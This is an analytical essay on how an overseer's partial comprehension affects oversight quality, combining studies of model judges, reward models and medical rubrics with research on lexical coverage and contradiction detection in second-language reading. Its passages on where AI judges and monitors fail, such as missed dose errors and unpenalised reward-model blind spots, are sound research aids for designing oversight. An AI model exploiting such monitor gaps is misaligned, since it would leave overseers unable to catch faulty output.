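# How the quality of oversight depends on how much the overseer understands

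## Partial comprehension and the possible shapes of its effect

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of an AI system as deliberately monitoring its operation and output and intervening when a risk calls for it. According to the paper, people can intervene well only if they understand enough to recognise that action is needed. Yet people and machines check many things they only partly understand, and it is not obvious how this affects their verdicts. The verdicts might get a little worse with each thing the checker fails to understand, or they might stay reliable up to a point and then become worthless.

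A hypothetical reviewer with intermediate Swahili checks medical answers that a language model has written for nurses in Zanzibar. One answer, about a woman with syphilis, is in good Swahili and names the right drug, benzathine penicillin, but gives the dose as 250,000 units, roughly a tenth of the standard 2.4 million. The Swahili wording is also invented, but *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) reports the dose from an English-language test of a candidate model for an offline assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar. Ren also withdrew a bilingual English and Swahili version of the assistant's instructions because nobody had evaluated it in Swahili.

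### Reading, knowing and judging

To catch the error, the reviewer has to understand the sentence containing the dose, know what the dose should be, and use both to reach a verdict. A reviewer can easily have one of these abilities without the others. A pharmacist who knows no Swahili may notice a wrong dose written in digits, but she will miss it if the number is spelled out in words. A native speaker without medical training will understand every word and still miss the error. Ren was in a similar position with the English answers, because a second AI model identified the dosing errors and Ren reports lacking the clinical expertise to confirm them. Edutopia's *Research Zeroes In on a Barrier to Reading (Plus, Tips for Teachers)* describes a classic experiment with a similar result, in which strong readers who knew little about baseball could recall and summarise a passage about it no better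 than weak readers who knew equally little.

A reviewer who reads the dose correctly and knows the rule can still reach the wrong verdict. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) tested language models on whether a person may take more of an over-the-counter medicine. The dosing rules were clear and could be given to the models, but the models still failed when they had to combine several doses over time or when the question left out important information.

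Partial comprehension means understanding some but not all of the content that a judgement needs. The percentage understood is a blunt measure, because our reviewer might follow 95% of the answer and miss the one phrase that gives the dose, or follow 60% and catch it. An intermediate reader can also often tell that a text is fluent, but this may be of little use in judging whether it is correct. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) compared medical answers in English and Hausa. Their raters scored language quality separately from clinical correctness because the answers that worried the researchers were "fluent, assured, and wrong".

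### Overseers, model judges and reward models

An overseer is a person or model that judges another system's output and can approve, reject or flag it. Researchers usually call a language model in this role an "LLM-as-a-judge", or model judge for short. Fu and Liu (2025) describe the usual setup in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*. The prompt gives the model its role, the criteria, the reply format and the item to review. The model returns either a verdict of correct or incorrect, or a grade, for instance from 1 to 5.

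A reward model is similar to a model judge. Developers train it to score outputs, then use the scores to train another model or to choose among that model's outputs. Its blind spots matter more than those of an ordinary judge because they affect the model trained on its scores. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about medical rubrics, which are checklists of criteria that a model judge applies to an answer. Developers have begun to use rubric scores as training rewards, so a clinical error that no criterion covers goes unpenalised in training as well as in evaluation.

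Organisations use overseers who only partly understand the work mainly because full comprehension is scarce. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, note that organisations let AI check AI out of necessity, because generative systems produce work far faster than people can review it. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) observes that the traditional check on medical translation does not scale, because it needs a bilingual expert for every pair of languages. Sometimes the employer acts as if its overseers understand enough. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, interviewed people who moderated Swahili posts for social media companies from Nairobi. Its report, *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (CDT, 2024), found that the contractors had hired almost only Kenyans, who then had to rule on Tanzanian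 posts they did not fully understand. The quality analyst they could ask was also Kenyan, and one moderator had a daily goal of a thousand items.

Overseers who do not understand an output may accept it anyway, a tendency called default approval. Chamisa (2026), in *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20*, relays a newspaper's account of a TikTok moderator in Kenya who spoke Amharic but received videos in Luo, Kikuyu, Dinka and dozens of other languages. If nothing looked wrong and nobody had reported the video, he usually left it up. If many users had reported it, he took it down. Chamisa builds moderation technology and so has an interest in the matter, but the moderator's routine is sensible for someone who cannot understand what he is watching.

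### Measuring the verdicts

Oversight quality is how well an overseer's verdicts separate good output from bad. Describing it requires at least the detection rate, which is the share of faulty outputs the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound outputs the overseer flags. Measuring either rate requires knowing the right verdicts, so testers usually seed errors. They deliberately put a fault into an output, such as changing 2.4 million to 250,000, and see whether the overseer notices.

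Suppose our reviewer checks 100 answers, of which 20 contain a seeded error.

| | Reviewer flags | Reviewer approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Sound answers | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The detection rate is 12/20, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is 8/80, or 10%. The reviewer is right on 12 + 72 = 84 answers, compared with 80 for a reviewer who approved everything without reading it.

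Kappa is a correction for this. It measures agreement between two raters, or between a rater and the truth, after subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here the reviewer flags 20% of the answers and 20% are faulty, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Observed agreement is 0.84, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, and it is 0 for the reviewer who approves everything, because that reviewer's observed and chance agreement are both 0.80.

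Real judges can also agree often with experts while missing most failures. Ren compared candidate model judges with physicians on whether medical answers met particular criteria. A dummy judge that always replied "met" agreed with the physicians' consensus 85.2% of the time and caught none of the failures. Llama-4 Maverick had the highest agreement of the real candidates, at 88.7%, but recognised only 44.6% of the criteria that physicians had marked as not met. GPT-5 agreed less often (71.8%) but recognised 81.9% of the unmet criteria.

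Kappa's own weakness is that it depends on how common the faults are. If the same reviewer checks 100 answers of which only 10 are faulty, and both rates stay the same, kappa drops from 0.5 to about 0.41. In the Hausa study by Oladimeji and colleagues, two raters agreed on whether an answer was harmful for 82.8% of the answers, but kappa was only 0.22. Harmful answers were the minority, so chance agreement was high. The raters also had different ideas of harm, as only one of them counted a garbled reply to an emergency as harmful.

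The two rates need separate attention because an overseer who does not understand something may approve it, as the TikTok moderator did, or reject it. Chen and colleagues had five model overseers judge recommendations, for example of a restaurant, that either met all of a user's criteria or broke one. Taken together, the overseers caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations in every condition. But as the assistant's account of its own checking grew more elaborate, the most susceptible overseer went from rejecting 58% of the good recommendations to rejecting 96%. When some reviews had no label saying which restaurant they described, about 60% of the false alarms cited the overseer's inability to match the evidence to its option.

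### Four candidate curves

Let *c* be the share of the needed content that an overseer understands, from 0 to 1. For oversight quality a convenient single figure is *Q*, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. The reviewer in the table has a *Q* of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. At *Q* = 0 the overseer flags good and bad outputs equally often, and the verdicts carry no usable information about quality. That is collapse. (*Q* is a simplification. It also moves when an overseer merely becomes more suspicious, which is why Chen and colleagues estimate the readiness to reject separately from the ability to tell good from bad.)

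The curve has four possible shapes worth considering. In these examples, *Q* is 0.8 at full comprehension and any bend in the curve comes at *c* = 0.6.

| Shape | Formula | *Q* at *c* = 0.5 | *Q* at *c* = 0.7 | *Q* at *c* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *Q* = 0.8*c* | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Broken line | *Q* = 0 up to *c* = 0.6, then 2(*c* − 0.6) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| S-curve | *Q* = 0.8 / (1 + e^(−20(*c* − 0.6))) | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
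| Flat line | *Q* = 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The straight line is the simplest case of gradual decline, in which similar losses of comprehension reduce quality by similar amounts. If it holds, any gain in comprehension helps, and a manager choosing between two reviewers can weigh one's better Swahili against the other's lower fee. A weak reviewer still provides a limited check, and several together may be worth having if they do not all miss the same things.

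A broken line has a threshold, a level of comprehension at which the slope changes sharply. In the version above, nobody below 0.6 should do the job. Language lessons that take a reviewer from 0.3 to 0.5 don't improve oversight, while an equal gain from 0.6 to 0.8 brings half of the possible improvement. Using a reviewer from below the threshold is also worse than it looks, because other people rely on the approvals; Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control. *How Much Knowledge Is Too Little?* (O'Reilly, Wang and Sabatini, 2019) reports a broken line between high-school students' knowledge of ecology and their comprehension of texts about it, though the study concerned reading, not catching errors.

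A broken line can also bend the other way, with oversight quality staying nearly level as comprehension falls from 1 to, say, 0.6, then dropping steeply. In that case, a reviewer well above the threshold needs no further lessons, and the danger is drifting below it unnoticed.

The S-curve has no sharp corner, but how closely it resembles a threshold depends on its steepness parameter (20 in the formula). At 20, *Q* climbs from a tenth to nine tenths of its maximum over about 22 percentage points of comprehension. At 100, the climb takes between 4 and 5 points, so the curve can be treated as a threshold when hiring. At 5, it would be hard to tell from a straight line in most data sets. Anyone who uses an overseer on the steep part of the curve needs to measure comprehension accurately, because a small error in comprehension leads to a large error in the expected quality.

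The line is flat when comprehension makes no difference, either because overseers catch the error at every level of comprehension or because they miss it at every level. Any pharmacist may spot a wrong dose written in digits, however little Swahili she knows. Farrow and colleagues found errors that were often missed when they inserted single errors into otherwise unchanged medical answers and had model judges score both versions against the same rubric. In one of their examples, a hundredfold overdose left the score indistinguishable from that of the safe answer. Dosage errors were among the least well detected, even though the clinical reviewers agreed strongly that such errors could change treatment. This was mainly because the rubrics seldom included a criterion for the fact that the error had changed, so a better command of the language would have helped the judges little. When the line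 is flat for this reason, the person choosing an overseer should spend the money on better criteria.

The effect of comprehension on oversight may differ between tasks, and between kinds of fault within a task. As a reviewer understands more, her judgments of tone could improve steadily while her judgments of doses improve abruptly at some point. Averaging the two would hide both patterns.

### Why languages make a good test, and where they stop

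Finding out which curve holds requires varying comprehension while keeping everything else constant. This is difficult within one language, because a harder text on the same subject usually contains different claims, and a text on a harder subject requires different knowledge. Parallel texts, which carry the same content in several languages, avoid both problems. The penicillin answer can be written in English, Swahili and Hausa with the same drug and the same wrong number, so a difference in the verdicts is probably due to the language. Fu and Liu chose their test material on this principle. A human reviewer would need different items in each language because she would remember the dose, but a model can judge the same item in any number of languages without remembering the earlier versions.

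The method depends on the quality of the translations. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares English and Swahili, reports that native speakers found systematic faults in the machine-translated prompts, including an invented word, "Msikh", for a Sikh. Oladimeji and colleagues had a fluent speaker write their Hausa questions, but one still used a Yoruba term, which seems to have confused the models. If the translation is bad, a bad verdict on it is weak evidence of how much the overseer understands.

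Much of what a model can do in Swahili comes from training on other languages, mostly English, an effect researchers call cross-lingual transfer. It matters most for low-resource languages, which have little training text. When a model judge misses the dose in Swahili, it may have misread the sentence, or it may have read it correctly and failed to apply what it knows about pharmacology. Parallel texts keep the content the same across languages, but the judge may still be able to use more of its knowledge in one language than in another. The choice of items also limits what a study can measure. Fu and Liu gave their judges only reference answers, so every verdict of "incorrect" counted as a mistake. That design can reveal false alarms in each language, but it can't measure how often judges detect errors, which requires items with seeded errors.

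Results from languages probably carry over only partly to an overseer who reads every word of an expert argument but cannot follow it. A reader who meets an unknown Swahili word generally knows that it is unknown and can look it up, whereas a reader who misses a gap in a proof may feel that she has understood it. Unknown words are also scattered through a text more or less regardless of where its mistakes are, but the difficult steps of an argument are a likely place for mistakes, so the same percentage of comprehension could leave an overseer of an argument worse off. For Swahili texts, fluent speakers can settle what the right verdict was. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that automated AI research will produce results that people find harder to understand, for instance because they use novel mathematics. There may at first be no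 human reader who understands such results well enough to settle the right verdict on them.

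## How comprehension falls as a reader knows fewer words

Since the 1980s, researchers on second-language reading have measured how much people understand of a text when they know only some of its words. Their measure of vocabulary knowledge, lexical coverage, is the percentage of running words in a text that the reader knows, counting a repeated word such as *the* every time it occurs. A reader with high coverage can still meet many unknown words. In *Research Investigating Lexical Coverage and Lexical Profiling*, Webb calculates that on a 400-word page, a reader with 95% coverage meets about 20 unknown words and a reader with 98% meets about eight. Webb finds that trainee teachers often guess 80% would be enough, which would leave 80 unknown words on the page.

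### Two studies and their pass marks

Batia Laufer of the University of Haifa met the same belief among teachers in the late 1980s. In *Lexical Thresholds and Alleged Threats to Validity*, Laufer (2021) traces it to cloze tests, which readers can complete even though every fifth word of the text is deleted. She doubted that reading with unknown words was like completing a cloze test, because the words a learner doesn't know are all content words, and they are sometimes so close together that the reader can't work out the meaning.

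In Laufer's 1989 study, learners underlined the words they did not know in a text, and a translation test then identified words they had wrongly claimed to know. Laufer compared each learner's coverage, the share of the text's words they knew, with a comprehension score. She counted anyone who scored at least 55% as a "reader". At 95% coverage, readers significantly outnumbered non-readers, and 95% became the first widely cited threshold. Laufer and Ravenhorst-Kalovski explain in *Lexical threshold revisited* (2010) that 55% was the pass mark of the learners' English course, and that most educators would now want a higher score. Learners with 95% coverage had a good chance of passing, but some learners passed at every lower level too.

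In 2000 Hu and Nation controlled coverage directly by replacing the rarer words in a 673-word story with invented ones. The remaining words were among the 2,000 most frequent in English. Sixty-six students on a pre-university course, in groups of 16 or 17, read the story at 80%, 90%, 95% or 100% coverage. They then took a multiple-choice test with 14 questions and a written recall test worth 124 points. "Adequate" comprehension meant scoring at least 12 on the first test and 70 on the second.

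| Coverage | Mean, multiple choice (of 14) | Mean, written recall (of 124) | Readers with "adequate" comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.06 | 24.60 | 0% |
| 90% | 9.50 | 51.31 | 19–25% |
| 95% | 10.18 | 61.00 | 35–41% |
| 100% | 12.24 | 77.17 | 59–88% |

The ranges in the last column reflect differences between the two tests. Hu and Nation concluded from these results that readers need about 98% coverage, a figure that teachers and researchers have repeated since. No group in the study read the story at 98%. Nation (2006) explains in *How Large a Vocabulary Is Needed For Reading and Listening?* that the figure came from a regression that estimated the coverage at which most learners would reach adequate comprehension.

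The coverage readers seem to need depends heavily on the pass mark. If we join Hu and Nation's four multiple-choice means with straight lines, the mean reaches their pass mark of 12 at about 99% coverage, 10 at about 94%, and 8, which is close to Laufer's 55%, at about 86%. Hu and Nation also chose their pass marks by looking at what most readers in the 100% group scored, so it is not surprising that most readers with lower coverage fell short.

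Individual readers' scores show the same effect. In the group with 90% coverage, three quarters got at least 9 of the 14 questions right, but only a quarter got 12. A teacher would therefore consider 90% coverage plenty if the passing score were 9, but far too low if it were 12.

Laufer and Ravenhorst-Kalovski accept that both thresholds could be correct for the level of comprehension each study demanded. They recommend 95% as a minimum and 98% as an optimum. They estimate that a reader needs 4,000 to 5,000 word families (a word with its inflections and common derivations) to know 95% of the words in academic texts, and 8,000 to know 98%.

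### 661 readers between 90% and 100%

Neither study tested enough levels of coverage to show the shape of the curve. In *The Percentage of Words Known in a Text and Reading Comprehension*, Schmitt, Jiang and Grabe (2011) tried to find out whether it was a straight line, a threshold or an S-curve. They tested learners of English in eight countries on two unaltered texts. One, from a Chinese textbook, was about climate change, which most people know something about. The other, from *The Economist*, described an experiment on exercise and mental acuity in mice. The two texts had almost identical scores on standard readability measures.

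To measure coverage, the researchers asked each participant which words they knew on a checklist of 150 items. The checklist had 120 words from the texts, including more than half of the texts' words outside the 1,000 most frequent in English, and 30 plausible nonwords such as *perrin*. The researchers excluded anyone who ticked four or more nonwords, because they were probably overestimating their vocabulary. A stricter limit of one nonword excluded another 178 people and did not change the results.

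Participants then answered 30 questions on each text, 14 of them multiple choice. The other 16 were blanks in a diagram of the text's structure, which participants could fill in only if they understood how the parts of the text were related. They could look back at the text as often as they liked, so the scores depended little on memory.

| Coverage | Mean score, both texts | Climate text (readers) | Mice text (readers) |
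|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50.5% | 52.2% (3) | 50.2% (18) |
| 92% | 54.2% | 57.3% (5) | 53.7% (34) |
| 94% | 59.1% | 66.8% (23) | 56.2% (60) |
| 96% | 62.4% | 68.6% (56) | 59.4% (120) |
| 98% | 68.3% | 71.1% (128) | 63.3% (72) |
| 100% | 75.3% | 76.2% (174) | 62.3% (13) |

Across the two texts, mean comprehension rose from about 50% among readers who knew 90% of the words to 75% among those who knew all of them. Scores dipped slightly at 93% but never jumped suddenly. Schmitt and colleagues estimate that comprehension rose by about 2.3 percentage points for each additional percentage point of words known, and conclude that there is no threshold, at least in this range. By their figures, a reader needs to know 95% of the words to reach 60% comprehension, and 98% or 99% to reach 70%.

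However, the combined line is probably too steep, because some of the rise comes from the change of text. At 90% coverage nearly all the scores came from the text about mice, and at 100% nearly all came from the easier text about the climate. On the mice text alone, comprehension rose by only about 12 points, and hardly at all after 95%, although just 13 people had full coverage of it. On the climate text it rose by 24 points, but that depends on three readers at the bottom. Neither text shows a sudden jump, but the slope is less certain.

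Coverage predicted individual readers' comprehension much less well than the averages suggest. The Spearman correlation between the two was only .407, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the readers in the same order. About 60% of the participants had at least 98% coverage, and this clustering probably lowered the correlation. But comprehension varied widely at every level of coverage, with about two thirds of readers scoring within 15 percentage points of the mean. One person with 90% coverage answered 26 of the 30 questions correctly, and another with 100% coverage answered seven. A vocabulary test of this kind could therefore help someone choose between two large pools of reviewers, but it would be a poor way to choose between two people.

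Schmitt and colleagues also tested 40 native speakers of English. At 98% coverage, the native speakers scored 70.3% and the learners 68.3%; at 100%, they scored 78.2% and 75.3%. None of the differences was statistically significant. Native speakers lost nearly as many marks as learners at full coverage, so limited English does not explain most of the quarter that learners lost. Both groups presumably lost marks because the questions also required inference and attention.

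The study has no results below 90% coverage because its exclusion rules removed everyone in that range. It excluded 319 of the 980 people tested because they ticked too many nonwords or attempted fewer than five of the 16 blanks for a text. Weaker students often left the blanks empty, so the exclusions may also have removed the weakest readers just above 90%, which would make the remaining ones look better than is typical.

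The straight line cannot continue far down, because at 2.3 points of comprehension per point of coverage it would reach zero at about 68% coverage. At 80% coverage, Hu and Nation's readers still got 43% of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Function words such as *the* and *of* make up 40% of the climate text and 46% of the mice text, but someone who knows only those words understands almost nothing. So the full curve must start almost flat and bend upwards somewhere, but the results from 90% to 100% coverage cannot show where.

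### Repeating Hu and Nation's experiment

Kremmel, Indrarathne and colleagues (2023), in *Unknown Vocabulary Density and Reading Comprehension*, repeated the experiment with 104 adults in Sri Lanka. They added a version at 98% coverage and a second, expository text, and could not fully reproduce the original results. On the story, multiple-choice scores differed significantly only between 80% and 90%, and short-answer scores only between 98% and 100%. On the expository text, readers at 98% did better than those at 95%, but also tended to do better than those at 100%. Knowing more words seems unlikely to make a text harder, so the likelier explanation is that, with only about 20 readers per version, some groups happened to contain better readers.

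In *Lexical Coverage and Reading Comprehension Revisited*, Webb, Pellicer-Sánchez and Wang (2025) gave the original story and multiple-choice test to 94 postgraduates at a British university, 80 of whom spoke Chinese as their first language. Mean scores rose from 9.73 out of 14 at 90% coverage to 10.32 at 95%, 11.43 at 98% and 12.64 at 100%. Only the differences between 100% and the two lowest levels were statistically significant. Coverage explained 11% of the variation in scores among readers below 100%.

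Webb and colleagues conclude that researchers may make too much of particular coverage figures, which is fair. But the lack of significant differences doesn't show that comprehension stayed the same, because the mean rose at every step and groups of 22 to 28 people are too small to establish differences of a mark or so. In this experiment, scores rose by 2.3 marks over the last five percentage points of coverage and by only 0.6 over the five before them. Hu and Nation's readers showed much the same pattern, with gains of 2.1 and 0.7 marks. For this story, at least, the first few unknown words seem to do the most damage, rather than comprehension holding up until too many words are missing. The mice text showed no such pattern, so the pattern may be peculiar to the story.

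Webb and colleagues also applied the pass marks of earlier studies to their own readers. The table gives the share who passed.

| Pass mark | 90% coverage | 95% coverage | 98% coverage | 100% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 86% | 95% | 89% | 95% |
| 70% | 59% | 82% | 82% | 95% |
| 85% | 23% | 27% | 61% | 91% |

With a pass mark of 55%, coverage seems to make little difference to the pass rate. With a pass mark of 70%, there seems to be a threshold between 90% and 95% coverage, and with a pass mark of 85%, the largest jump in the pass rate comes between 95% and 98% coverage. All three patterns come from the same 94 test papers, whose mean scores rise with coverage without any such jump.

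### The case for a threshold

There are reasons to expect a real threshold, beyond the apparent one that a pass mark can create. Laufer borrowed the term from J. Charles Alderson, who asked in 1984 whether reading in a foreign language is a reading problem or a language problem. People who read well in their first language often read badly in their second. Alderson, like Mark Clarke before him, proposed that readers need a minimum knowledge of the new language before they can apply their existing reading skills to it, an idea known as the linguistic threshold hypothesis. These skills include guessing a word from its context, following the structure of an argument and telling main points from details. Comprehension should rise faster above the minimum, because each new word there also helps readers use these skills.

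Guessing from context does seem to need a minimum of known words. In a small exploratory study that Laufer published in 2020, readers of Hu and Nation's story worked out 52% of the unknown words when they knew 90% of the words in the text, 80% when they knew 95%, and 82% when they knew 98%. Correct guesses raised the share of words they understood from 90% to about 95%, and from 95% to about 99%. But comprehension was nearly the same in the three groups, at 81%, 82% and 81%. The readers were explicitly asked to infer the unknown words, which may have led them to read with unusual care.

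Schmitt and colleagues may have found a similar effect. Readers who knew 94% of the words, or 96% or more, scored 8 to 14 points higher on the climate text than on the mice text, presumably because they knew more about the subject. Between 90% and 93%, there was no clear difference. This would fit the idea that readers can use their knowledge of a topic only once they understand enough of the words. However, only 18 of the climate scores fell in that range, and the researchers acknowledge that there may have been too few scores to show a difference.

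Ludewig, Hübner and Schroeder (2022), in *Vocabulary, text coverage, word frequency and the lexical threshold in elementary school*, looked for a bend at much lower coverage, among 924 German fourth graders. They expected one because, in the model of reading they used, known words activate concepts, and readers understand a text by linking those concepts. The number of possible links grows faster than the number of concepts. If a reader knows a share *c* of the concepts in a text, she knows both ends of only about *c*² of the links, which is 81% when *c* is 0.9 but 25% when *c* is 0.5. Between 0.9 and 1 this curve is almost straight, so Schmitt and colleagues could have found a straight line even if the full relationship is curved.

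The children took a multiple-choice test on synonyms and answered questions about four short texts, but nobody tested whether they knew the words in those texts. Instead, Ludewig and colleagues estimated coverage from the synonym scores and from how often each word occurs in a collection of 500 children's books. The estimated chance that a child knows a word is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b*(*f* − *θ*)))

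where *f* is the frequency of the word on a logarithmic scale, *θ* is the frequency at which that child has an even chance of knowing a word, and *b*, about 1.3, sets how quickly the chance changes with frequency. A child's coverage of a text is the average of *P* over all its words.

A curve described the relationship between coverage and comprehension slightly better than a straight line, explaining 54.4% of the differences in reading ability rather than 51.8%. A broken line put the bend at 56% coverage (95% confidence interval 52% to 60%), but how sharp the bend is remains unclear. As printed, the slopes imply that ten more points of coverage corresponded to about 0.7 more marks out of 20 below the bend and 0.8 above it, which is hardly a threshold. However, the second figure may be the increase in slope, which software for broken-line regression often reports. In that case, the line would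 be more than twice as steep above the bend as below it.

A more basic reason for caution is that the bend appeared only after Ludewig and colleagues converted the synonym scores into coverage. When they plotted comprehension against the scores themselves, a curve did not fit significantly better than a straight line. A child who already knows the common words must learn many rare ones to gain one point of coverage, so equal gains in vocabulary add less and less coverage. For the same children, comprehension can therefore rise steadily with vocabulary and ever faster with coverage.

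The evidence for a threshold in topic knowledge is stronger. The broken line that *How Much Knowledge Is Too Little?* reports for ecology is based on the scores of 3,534 students. It was more than four times as steep above the threshold (a slope of 0.81) as below it (0.18). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Lack of Background Knowledge Can Hinder Reading Comprehension*, the students came from 37 American schools, and the threshold was about 59% of the marks on the knowledge test. To answer the 34 comprehension questions, they had to summarise the texts, recognise opinions and incorrect information, and apply what they had read. Their knowledge of another topic did not fully explain the pattern, so the threshold was not just a difference between strong and weak students.

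Guessing might make the line below the threshold look flatter than it is. In one section of the knowledge test, students saw 44 words and had to decide which were related to ecosystems, so anyone who guessed throughout would still have got about half right. Differences between low scores on such a test are partly luck, which doesn't help anyone understand a text. A test that students could not score on by guessing would help to settle this. The study also covered a single topic, and the researchers planned to look for similar thresholds in others.

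### What coverage leaves out

Lexical coverage treats a text as a collection of separate words. Schmitt and colleagues' checklist showed only whether readers thought they knew what a word meant, and a reader who knows one meaning of *culture* may still misread a sentence about bacteria. Nation's software, which researchers use to estimate how many words a text requires, counts *March* the month and *march* the verb as the same word. It also misses phrases, counting *according to* as two ordinary words. Nation argues that phrases whose meaning can't be worked out from their words are rare in English, so missing them may matter little for a novel, but a single one can change the meaning of an instruction.

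Counting the words a reader knows leaves out grammar. A learner may know every word in "do not give the second injection unless the fever has returned" and still misunderstand it. Laufer and Ravenhorst-Kalovski knew of no research that had tried to define the minimum grammar needed for reading, though others had done so for vocabulary.

Knowing the topic can make up for several percentage points of vocabulary coverage. Readers who knew 95% of the words in the climate text understood it about as well as readers who knew all the words in the mice text, with mean scores of 61% and 62%. The kind of text matters too. Nation cites a study by Kurnia in which few learners adequately understood a non-fiction text even at 98% coverage.

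Coverage also gives every word the same weight. Schmitt and colleagues defend this by arguing that a word central to a text usually occurs several times, so readers have several chances to work it out. That is plausible for the gist of an article, but some words are better indicators than others of whether a reader will understand the text. In the ecology study, recognising *ecosystems*, *habitat* and *species* as relevant to the topic was more closely linked to comprehension than recognising *bioremediation* or *fauna*.

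The sentence "Nur die Weibchen der Stechmücken saugen Blut" (only female mosquitoes suck blood), from the German tests, shows how little an average can reveal. Ludewig and colleagues estimate that a child with an average vocabulary has a 98% chance of knowing each of the articles *die* and *der*, but only a 25% chance of knowing *Weibchen* (females), 9% for *Stechmücken* (mosquitoes), 41% for *saugen* (suck) and 61% for *Blut* (blood). Her expected coverage of the sentence is about 60%, but if we treat the words as independent, her chance of knowing all four nouns and verbs is about 0.6%. A child with a large vocabulary has an expected coverage of 81%, but only about a one in six chance of knowing all four.

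The comprehension tests tend to miss this problem. Schmitt and colleagues avoided questions that depended on a particular word, because they wanted to measure vocabulary and comprehension separately, and none of Hu and Nation's multiple-choice questions contained an invented word. The scores therefore mostly measure how well readers understood the general sense of a text, but someone checking it for errors may need a detail that occurs only once, such as a dose.

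## How well people judge texts they only partly understand

Readers can use the wording of a comprehension question to find the answer in a text. If asked how fast Arctic ice has shrunk since 1953, for example, they can search for the date and copy out the figure. When they check the same text for errors, they don't know which sentences to doubt, or whether any are wrong.

According to *Readers' Behavior during a Monitoring Task in English as a Foreign Language* (Calvo Valiente, Gómez López and colleagues, 2024), to notice a contradiction a reader must work out the meaning of both statements, hold them in mind at the same time, compare them, and see that they cannot both be true. Noticing a false statement takes much the same steps, except that one of the two statements comes from the reader's own knowledge.

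Judging a text requires working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. Weak readers of a foreign language use much of it to translate words and consciously apply grammar rules. To cope, they read the text in shorter pieces, so they are less likely to have two statements several sentences apart in mind together.

### Contradictions planted in a text

Calvo Valiente and colleagues gave short English texts on popular science to 169 Spanish trainee teachers. One text included an early statement that the Earth would be freezing without the greenhouse effect and, five sentences later, a claim that the greenhouse effect must disappear completely to make the planet more habitable. The students had to write down anything that made the text hard to understand, including contradictions, but nobody told them that the researchers had planted one.

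The table gives the results by the students' level on the Common European Framework (CEFR), which runs from A1 for beginners to C2 for near-native speakers.

| English level | Students | Reported the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 16 | 12.5% |
| A2 | 59 | 20.3% |
| B1 | 37 | 59.5% |
| B2 or C1 | 57 | 61.4% |

This looks much more like a threshold than anything in the vocabulary studies. Detection nearly triples between A2 and B1, and barely changes from B1 upwards. But the texts were written at A2 to B1 level, so the jump comes at about the point where the students' English matched the texts, and harder texts would probably move it to a higher level. CEFR levels also aren't equal steps in comprehension. If B1 students understood far more of these texts than A2 students did, the table could reflect a steady rise in detection with comprehension.

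Even the best group missed nearly 40% of the contradictions. People reading in their native language miss some too. In an earlier Spanish study that Calvo Valiente and colleagues cite, trainee teachers with low or intermediate English detected 78.3% of planted inconsistencies in Spanish and 33.3% in English.

The weaker students were not careless. The software hid every sentence until the student clicked on it, so the researchers could see what each student read and for how long. All of the students read every sentence at least once at their normal pace or slower, and their effort, measured against that pace, had no significant relation to their level of English. All 71 students who reported the contradiction went back and forth between the two conflicting sentences, compared with only seven of the 98 who did not report it.

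Calvo Valiente and colleagues conclude that most of the unsuccessful students had understood both sentences but never compared them, though the researchers assumed this understanding without testing it. A student who already suspects a contradiction will also go back to check, so rereading may result from noticing the contradiction as much as it leads to noticing it. The researchers' conclusion does agree with *The Process and Product of Coherence Monitoring in Young Readers* (Currie, Francey and colleagues, 2021), which compared 85 English-speaking sixth graders with 94 who spoke Spanish and English. As Calvo Valiente and colleagues describe that study, the children who missed inconsistencies had taken in the information but failed to detect the conflict as they read.

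### Fluent readers who still miss reversed claims

If the comparison is the hard part, people who know nearly every word should still miss some contradictions. Gómez, Insa and Sanjosé tested this in *Postgraduates’ Science Comprehension Monitoring in EFL* (2015) with Spanish postgraduates who had degrees in English and a level of C1 or higher, 33 in the first study and 26 in the second. Each participant read three texts in English and three in Spanish, all a little over 200 words, and underlined whatever seemed absurd or incoherent.

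Every text contained two local errors and two reversed main ideas. A local error was an adjective that did not fit its noun, such as "hot ice". A reversed main idea was a statement in the final summary that contradicted the text's earlier explanation, such as the claim that Arctic sea ice was increasing.

| Share of errors detected | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Local errors, first study | 69% | 80% |
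| Reversed main ideas, first study | 47% | 78% |
| Local errors, second study | 53% | 69% |
| Reversed main ideas, second study | 35% | 78% |

In Spanish, the postgraduates caught local errors and reversed main ideas about equally well. In English, their detection rate fell by 11 to 16 percentage points for local errors and by 31 to 43 for reversed main ideas. Vocabulary can hardly explain the drop. They marked about one word as unknown for every two English texts, so by their own account they knew more than 99% of the words, well above the share that vocabulary researchers recommend.

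Gómez and colleagues suggest two explanations. Readers may process a text in a foreign language sentence by sentence, without connecting distant parts of it. Or their existing beliefs, including those formed by what they have just read, may suppress the contradictory statement, so that they read what they expect.

The design leaves some doubt about the size of the gap. The English texts always came first, because the researchers did not want practice in Spanish to alert the readers to errors in English. By the time they reached the Spanish texts, the readers had seen three summaries with reversed claims and may have learned to look for them. The Spanish texts also covered different topics. Practice could explain part of the pattern, but to explain all of it, practice would have to help far more with main ideas than with adjectives.

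Neither of these Spanish studies reports a false-alarm rate, so the detection rates alone do not settle the readers' oversight quality.

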